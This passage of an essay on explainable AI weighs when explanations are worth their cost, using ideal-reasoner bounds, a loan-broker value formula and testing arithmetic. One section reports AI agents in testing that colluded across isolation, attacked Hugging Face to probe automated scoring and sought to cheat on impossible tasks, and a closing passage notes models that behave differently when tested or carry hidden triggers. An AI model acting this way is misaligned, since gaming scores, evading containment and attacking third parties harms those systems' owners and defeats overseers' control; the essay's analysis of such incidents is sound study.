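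Real doctors may overlook the shadow or misjudge what it means, and a heat map could then help them. Anyone who offers such an explanation assumes that its readers don't make full use of the information they already have. The ideal reasoner's score is still useful as an upper limit. In the example, no heat map could raise a doctor's average above 0.54.

The proof also takes the model as given. In another task from Guo and colleagues, an auditor has to decide whether a developer trained a model on toxic comments. Two models could give the same output for the same input and still differ internally, so an explanation based on internal activity might be informative even to an ideal reasoner. When a language model acted as the auditor, its accuracy did not improve when it was given one or two internal features, and rose by 4 percentage points when it was given five. An ideal reasoner would have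 made almost all of its possible improvement with the first three, so the language model left some of the information unused.

Guo and colleagues recommend checking, before an experiment with people, how much an ideal reasoner would gain from the inputs and how much of that gain people already achieve without explanations. For the biopsy decision, with real hospital data and ε set to 0.5, the ideal reasoner's gain was about 0.12, a quarter of the score without any information. The second check showed about as much room for improvement, but it used a simple program that read radiologists' reports in place of doctors. LIME, SHAP and two kinds of example each contained far less information about the disease than the patients' data did, so they could help mainly by drawing a doctor's attention to something in the data.

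An experiment can show that explanations improve decisions without showing why. In the study of deceptive hotel reviews that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, heat maps raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. Random highlighting contains no information about the review, so much of the improvement may have come from something else, such as more careful reading.

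Predicting the model's next output is useful to the doctor only if it helps them understand the patient's disease, but an applicant who wants recourse needs to know what the model will output next. Prediction is therefore valuable for some decisions and not others, which fits the weak version of the predictive requirement better than the strong one.

This approach depends on the score including everything that matters. A commenter on Jessica Hullman's post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagined an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student not to major in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the physics department mistreats women, she might enrol anyway out of indignation. If the score measured only regret, the explanation would count as harmful. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the stated decision leaves out something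 important.

### When no explanation is needed

High stakes alone don't create a need for explanations. In the 2017 paper that proposed the forward simulation test, Doshi-Velez and Kim described two situations in which a system's outputs don't need to be explained. In one, mistakes have no serious consequences, as with software that places advertisements. In the other, people have studied the problem so well, and tested the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their example was software that prevents aircraft collisions. A collision would be a disaster, but engineers can define one precisely and test for it.

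Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for explanation arises when nobody can fully specify what the system should do. They distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty. Engineers can measure the error in an estimate of an aircraft's position and allow for it without an explanation. But a bank that wants to lend fairly can't list every way a model might be unfair, so it has reason to examine why the model rejects applicants.

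Their second situation also assumes that the system is still used in conditions like those it was tested in. A bank's experience with one group of applicants may be little help when it opens a branch in a different area. If two aircraft nearly collide despite a well-tested system, investigators can't learn what went wrong from its good record. They need an explanation of that one event, even if the system rarely needs explaining otherwise.

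### Putting a price on it

Imagine a loan broker who advises clients on whether to apply to the bank. She can't run its model, but she has an explanation of one client's refusal and uses it to predict the model's decisions for similar clients. A simplified formula for the value of the explanation is

value = N(a·G − b·H) + B − C

Here N is the number of similar cases. The explanation corrects a share a of her predictions, with a gain of G each, and leads her to get wrong a share b that she would otherwise have got right, with a loss of H each. B is the explanation's value to the refused client, who may want to contest the decision or correct an error, and C is the cost of producing and checking the explanation.

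Suppose the explanation corrects 15 per cent of her predictions and spoils 7 per cent, a simulatability gain of 0.08, and G and H are both $500. She then gains $75 per case from corrections and loses $35 from spoiled predictions, a net gain of $40 per case. The table shows how the first term of the formula changes with the number of cases and the harm.

| Similar cases (N) | Harm per spoiled prediction (H) | N(a·G − b·H) |
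|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $500 | $800,000 |
| 1 | $500 | $40 |
| 20,000 | $1,100 | −$40,000 |
| 20,000 | $2,500 | −$2,000,000 |

With 20,000 similar cases, most of an explanation's value comes from prediction, and the explanation could be worth having even if it does nothing for the refused client (B = 0). If producing and checking it costs $60,000 (C), it pays for itself after 1,500 cases at $40 each. With one similar case, prediction contributes only $40, so the value depends mainly on B and C. The bank has retired the model that refused Maria because she was a woman, so in her case N is zero and the value is B − C. The strong version of the predictive requirement amounts to claiming that B is always zero.

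Suppose an explanation corrects 15 per cent of a user's predictions and spoils 7 per cent, which raises her accuracy by 8 percentage points. If each corrected prediction is worth $500 and each spoiled one costs $2,500, the explanation loses $2 million over 20,000 cases. It does net harm whenever a spoiled prediction costs more than about 2.1 times what a corrected one is worth, but a researcher who reported only the gain in accuracy would still recommend it. Another explanation that corrects 9 per cent and spoils 1 per cent raises accuracy by the same amount, but gains $400,000 over the same cases.

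If the first explanation comes with a statement of where it applies, the broker could also ignore it elsewhere. Suppose this halves the number of cases to 10,000, and that among these the explanation corrects 15 per cent of predictions and spoils 1 per cent. With H at $2,500, the explanation is now worth $500,000. A bank that expects people to reuse its explanations therefore has a reason to state their scope.

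These figures assume that a and b are known, but in practice they are estimated from a test. If 200 independent test predictions included 30 corrections and 14 spoiled ones, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the original value per case, with G and H at $500, would run from about $8 to $72. Over 20,000 cases, that is between $160,000 and $1.44 million. The test would show that the explanation helps on average, but would give only a rough estimate of how much. It would also be of little use if the later clients differed from those in the test.

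### Higher stakes require more tests

As H increases, the broker needs stronger evidence that b is small. Suppose an explanation misleads people in a proportion p of cases. The chance that n independent tests include no misleading case is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If explanations mislead in 1 per cent of cases, the chance of getting through 300 tests without a misleading case is just under 5 per cent. So if 300 tests produce none, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. To be equally confident that it is below 0.01 per cent, we need about 30,000 tests without a misleading case. If one test does produce a misleading case, showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 470 tests instead of 300.

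The broker's expected gain from corrections is $75 per case, so by the formula for value, b·H must stay below $75. If a spoiled prediction costs $7,500, b must be below 1 per cent, and showing that it is takes 300 clean tests. If a spoiled prediction costs $750,000, b must be below 0.01 per cent, which takes 30,000 clean tests to show. When the gain stays the same, a hundredfold increase in potential harm requires a hundred times as many tests.

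Current self-explanations are far from these limits. Mayne and colleagues found that 6 to 15 per cent of them left every predictor wrong, and even a 6 per cent rate would produce about 18 misleading cases in 300 tests.

Running enough tests may be impossible for rare and serious cases. A hospital that sees a particular emergency five times a year would need 60 years to collect 300 cases, and 6,000 years to collect 30,000. It would also have to keep the same model throughout, because the same kind of explanation might be misleading for a new model.

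The hospital could use simulated emergencies or less serious cases instead, but it would then have to assume that explanations work equally well in real emergencies. It could also reduce the harm. If a second doctor catches 99 of every 100 mistakes before anyone acts on them, a mistake that would have cost $750,000 costs $7,500 on average, and 300 clean tests are enough. But the hospital would need evidence that the second doctor is that reliable, and that the same explanation doesn't mislead both doctors.

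### Explaining one serious incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. They published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

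OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and had started looking for ways to cheat. The attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the automated scoring worked, not to steal the answers. The agents expected a scorer to check how they had solved each task, although Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not included one.

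This explanation is useful even if nothing similar happens again. Hugging Face can reasonably ask why the attack happened, and OpenAI has to decide what to repair before it continues testing. If the agents had mainly been trying to get the answers, the priority might have been to protect the answers better. If impossible tasks led them to study the scoring, OpenAI also has a reason to remove those tasks. These benefits are part of B in the formula.

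Wijk and colleagues estimate that their investigation used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models, which they received free, not counting the time of the people involved. With the broker's figures, one similar case would contribute only $40 towards that. But if G and H were both $5 million, the same 8-point gain would be worth $400,000 in a single future incident. High stakes can therefore make up for a small number of cases in this calculation, but nobody can estimate a or b from one incident.

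The evidence about the incident itself was also hard to assess. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, too many to read in the six days they spent at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no specific sign that it had lied, but they were not confident they would have detected a lie. They are less sure of their conclusions than they would be about a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt worries that future investigations will be even harder.

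In July, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate incidents involving AI agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies would address its causes. These questions are harder to answer than what happened, because researchers need to change the conditions and see what the agents do.

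Researchers could give some agents impossible tasks and others possible ones, in a secure copy of the test environment, and count how many in each group try to cheat. One incident could then lead to hundreds of test cases for the claim that impossible tasks cause cheating. The experiment would be less useful for explaining how 700 agents came to join an attack, because that may have depended on who contacted whom over several days. It would also not show where the tendency came from. A researcher suggested to Wijk and colleagues that training agents to collaborate might have contributed, but their investigation did not cover the cause.

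### Readable models for high-stakes decisions

If serious decisions require so much evidence about explanations, it may be better to use a model that doesn't need them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made this case in 2019, arguing that a post-hoc explanation can't match a complex model everywhere, because one that did could fully replace the model. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and people often can't tell which those are.

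Rudin also disputed the assumption that readable models are less accurate. She thought there was often little or no difference in accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or income. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will be arrested again. In data from Florida, a short list of rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicted another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules may be objectionable, but a defendant can see that being young or male can count against someone, and can object to this in court.

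The first part of her argument works best against surrogate models that imitate a whole model. Neither it nor Babic and Cohen's charge of insincerity applies to a claim about a single altered application. But someone who applies such a claim to other cases can still make mistakes, as the broker's failed predictions show.

Whether a readable model can replace a complex one depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer's additive models predicted outcomes almost as well as their complex ones, which supports Rudin's view for tabular data. But small differences in accuracy can matter when there are many decisions. For open-ended language tasks, there may be no readable alternative, since nobody has built a capable language model whose calculations a person can follow from beginning to end.

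Suppose the broker predicts 70 per cent of the bank's decisions correctly without an explanation and 78 per cent with one. If the bank used a readable rule and published it, she could predict all of them. Correcting the other 30 per cent of her predictions would be worth $150 per case, compared with $40 for the explanation. If the readable rule makes more bad lending decisions, and each costs $5,000, the two options are equally good when its error rate is 2.2 percentage points higher, because 0.022 × $5,000 equals the $110 difference in benefit. If the gap in error rates is smaller, the readable rule is better. Higher stakes raise the cost of both the extra errors and misleading explanations.

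Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has a similar concern but hopes for a different solution. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he writes that businesses avoid AI in some high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because they can't set firm limits on its behaviour, and a few mistakes could do great harm. He wants researchers to understand the inside of complex models well enough to limit the range of possible errors, so that businesses could keep the more capable models. This depends on future methods, while a bank with a table of applicant data can follow Rudin's advice now.

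A model's internal workings also need to be translated into terms people can use before they help anyone make a decision. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, give the example of a radiologist, who needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on medically relevant features and gains little from a list of active pixels. Like Guo and colleagues, they would judge explanations partly by the decisions those explanations make possible, though they still see value in exploratory research that has no immediate use. The same standard applies to readable models, since a doctor with five minutes may get no help from a list of 500 rules, even if every rule is open to inspection.

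### Detailed and coarse predictions

Scale can also mean the complexity of the system. Some critics of research into the internals of AI models argue that no method can predict the behavior of a very large system in detail faster than running it. They compare such systems with cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a simple fixed rule. In some automata, changing one cell at the start leads to a completely different pattern later, and the only way to find the pattern after a thousand steps is to calculate all thousand, even though the rule is fully known.

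The critics add that an AI system's behaviour depends on its surroundings as well as its internal workings. Researchers might understand every part of an agent and still fail to predict what it will do among hundreds of other agents, or with a tool not yet invented. Ecologists face a similar problem in predicting how an invasive species will spread. If the critics are right, an explanation of one output by a large system may support few reliable predictions about the system's behaviour in new surroundings, and almost no explanation would meet a requirement to predict similar cases in detail.

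The usual reply is that many decisions need only coarse predictions. Someone who understands how a strong chess program works can't predict its next move without running it, but can predict that it will beat an amateur. We also predict people's actions from their goals and habits without knowing the state of their brains. Amodei notes that we understand economies and snowflakes in principle but not in detail.

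Coarse predictions can be enough for an organisation that plans for many cases at once. If a bank knows that its model wrongly refuses about 2 per cent of self-employed applicants, it can have staff review all refusals in that group without predicting which ones are wrong. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident suggests another coarse prediction, that agents given impossible tasks will often look for ways to cheat. OpenAI can check that its tasks are possible without knowing which agent will try what.

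The critics accept that coarse predictions sometimes work, but say these predictions are limited in scope and depend on getting the underlying principles right. Evolutionary biology explains why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females, but such precise predictions are rare in that field. Others reply that predictability is a matter of degree. Chemists predict new cases much better than ecologists do, and nobody yet knows which field the study of large AI models will resemble more. AI researchers do have an advantage over ecologists, because they can repeat their experiments exactly.

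How coarse a prediction can be depends on the stakes. Suppose an agent stays within its permissions in 99.9 per cent of tasks. If the violations are trivial, that rate may be all a manager needs to know. But 20,000 tasks would produce about 20 violations, and if any one of them could be a disaster, the manager needs to know what might cause it. A reliable limit on what the agent can do in any circumstances is also a coarse prediction, but it would help more here than the rate. The manager may be able to get that limit by restricting the agent's access, without explaining the agent.

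### Running the model instead

When someone can run a model on new cases, an explanation that predicts its outputs can save them at most the cost of those runs. If the bank gave the broker access at 10 cents a run, she could check all 20,000 clients for $2,000 and get the right answer every time. The explanation's predictive value to her would then fall from $800,000 to at most $2,000. The explanation may still help the refused client, because B doesn't depend on whether the broker can run the model.

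Access therefore matters at least as much as the quality of the explanation. But lenders have reasons to refuse it, such as protecting trade secrets or preventing people from gaming the model. When they refuse, applicants have to rely on explanations.

A model with 50 yes/no conditions has about 1.1 quadrillion possible inputs, and running them all at a million per second would take more than 35 years. Even someone with full access can't run every case, so it works better to combine running the model with explaining it than to do either alone. As Douglas's account suggested, an explanation can help them choose which cases to run.

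Running a model can also be dangerous or impractical. A loan model only returns a decision, but an agent may send messages, spend money or attack another company's computers. Researchers can run the agent in isolation, but isolation can fail, as it did in the Hugging Face incident. Repeating that incident exactly would also require recreating several days of communication among hundreds of agents whose choices are partly random, so researchers could at best learn how often something similar happens.

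Testing a model's behaviour is less informative when the model might act differently because someone is testing it. Amodei compares asking a model about deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may yield some information but is obviously unreliable. Orgad and colleagues similarly doubt that auditors can find every hidden trigger for bad behaviour by testing inputs and outputs alone. Even a thousand reassuring runs may show only how such a model behaves in tests. An explanation based on its internal workings could in principle reveal more, but only if someone had first shown that such explanations are correct for models known to deceive.
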